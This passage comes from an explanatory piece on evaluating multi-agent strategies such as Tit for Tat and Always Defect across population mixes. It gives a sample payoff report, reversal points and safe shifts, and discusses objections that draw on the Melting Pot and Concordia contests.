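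Running ten games for each of the 50 mixed combinations at three levels of risk took 1,500 games. With six players and ten rounds per game, that is 90,000 decisions by language models. Leaving out the other 155 combinations saved 4,650 games and 279,000 decisions.

A tester who expects only one or two mixes can avoid the table by playing games with groups drawn at random from each mix. The most common groups then get the most games, but a very different mix would need new games.

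### A sample report

The table below is a short report for someone choosing between Tit for Tat and Always Defect in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It adds two mixes to the two used earlier and includes the co-players' scores. All figures come from the original three-by-three payoff table.

| | 80% Always Cooperate, 10% each of the others | Equal shares | 80% Tit for Tat, 10% each of the others | 80% Always Defect, 10% each of the others |
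|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat's score | 27.9 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 13.2 |
| Always Defect's score | 42.4 | 24.7 | 17.2 | 14.4 |
| Co-players' score against Tit for Tat | 28.4 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| Co-players' score against Always Defect | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Safe shift | 40% | 5% | 30% | 3% |

Worst case against any opponent: 9 for Tit for Tat and 10 for Always Defect.

Reversal point with 10% Always Defect: Tit for Tat leads if Always Cooperate makes up less than about 40% of the population.

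The score lines show the deployer what to expect in each mix, and no strategy is best in all of them. Always Defect leads in three of the four columns, but that count doesn't show that it is better overall, because the tester chose the columns and could easily have added more with a majority of Tit for Tat.

The co-player lines show how a strategy affects other players' scores. Where most players always cooperate, Always Defect gains 14.5 points over Tit for Tat, but its opponents lose 26.5. A deployer accountable for the effect on other people's agents might reject Always Defect even in the mix where it scores best.

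The worst case matters most if opponents are likely to look for weaknesses. Here it hardly helps in choosing between the two strategies, because their worst cases are only 1 point apart. This game is small enough to calculate the worst case exactly over all possible opponents. In a larger game, the report should give the largest loss found by a search and describe the search.

To choose an agent, the deployer only needs to know whether unconditional cooperators are likely to make up more than 40% of the deployment population, which is the reversal point. If past matches suggest about 15%, Tit for Tat is the better choice. If estimates range from 30% to 50%, learning more about future opponents would help the deployer more than running further matches.

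The safe shift, which comes from the margin rule, is how far the population can change in any direction before the agents' ranking might reverse. The 30% shift gives the deployer some room for error, but 3% or 5% is too little to justify a firm ranking. These figures cover only the three listed opponents, so the report should also name the opponents that were left out.

### Objections to these designs

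Testing against several possible populations still relies on guesses about which one the agent will meet. A single tournament also relies on a guess, but its results don't show how much the ranking depends on it. With a payoff table, the deployer can correct the guess later without running new matches.

Averaging an agent's scores across the guesses can hide a result that the deployer could not accept. Suppose the deployer thinks a population of mostly Always Cooperate and one of mostly Tit for Tat are equally likely. Always Defect then averages 29.8 points across the two, and Tit for Tat averages 27.9. But Always Defect would score either 42.4 or 17.2, and a deployer that could not accept the lower score would want to see both. In pairwise games, averaging the scores gives the same answer as testing in the average mix, so a single average has the same problem as a test in one population.

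Publishing the co-players creates another difficulty, because developers can then train against them. Melting Pot relies on researchers to follow its rule against this. To estimate the highest possible scores, Leibo and colleagues trained a separate agent directly on each test. On some tests, these agents scored far above the ordinary ones, so a developer who broke the rule could gain a lot.

Keeping some co-players private helps, but developers learn a little about them from every score they receive. Concordia's entrants made 878 submissions during the contest, and many adjusted their agents after watching the leaderboard. It is safer to publish one set of co-players for development, use a private set only for final tests, and report both scores. A large gap suggests the agent has specialised, although the private set may just be harder. Leibo and colleagues suggest using newer agents as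 co-players over time. The tester then has to run some old agents against the new set, or scores from different years won't be comparable.

The agent itself may also change the deployment mix, for example when people copy a winner. Suppose new copies of Always Defect replace players of every type in the population that is mostly Always Cooperate. Always Defect still scores more than Tit for Tat would at every stage, so the ranking stays correct. But once the copies have replaced more than 45% of the population, Always Defect earns less than the 27.9 points Tit for Tat would have earned at the start. A developer that expects wide adoption should therefore test its agent at several shares of the population, from a single copy to the whole population, and report the scores as well as the ranking.

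No test can cover opponents that developers will build in response to the agent's success. The deployer can record which opponents the agent meets in use, recalculate its scores as the mix of opponents changes, and run new matches when an unfamiliar type becomes common.

### When one tournament is enough

A single tournament is enough if its entrants are the population that matters. For example, the organiser of a closed competition who wants to know which entrant scored highest needs only enough matches to reduce the effect of chance.

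One tournament can also be enough to choose between two agents for deployment if one dominates the other across a varied field, or if the winner's safe shift is larger than any population change the deployer considers likely. The deployer can check both conditions from the full payoff table, but not from a published list of average scores.

Using one tournament to choose candidates for further tests risks excluding the agent that would do best in them. In the Concordia contest, Cgcal won the final by all four methods, but it had qualified with an Elo rating only 6 points above the best agent that missed out. One of the voting rules had ranked it eighth in the first stage, and an experimental fifth method had ranked it 13th. Cgcal would have missed the five-agent final if the organisers had used either of those methods to choose the finalists.
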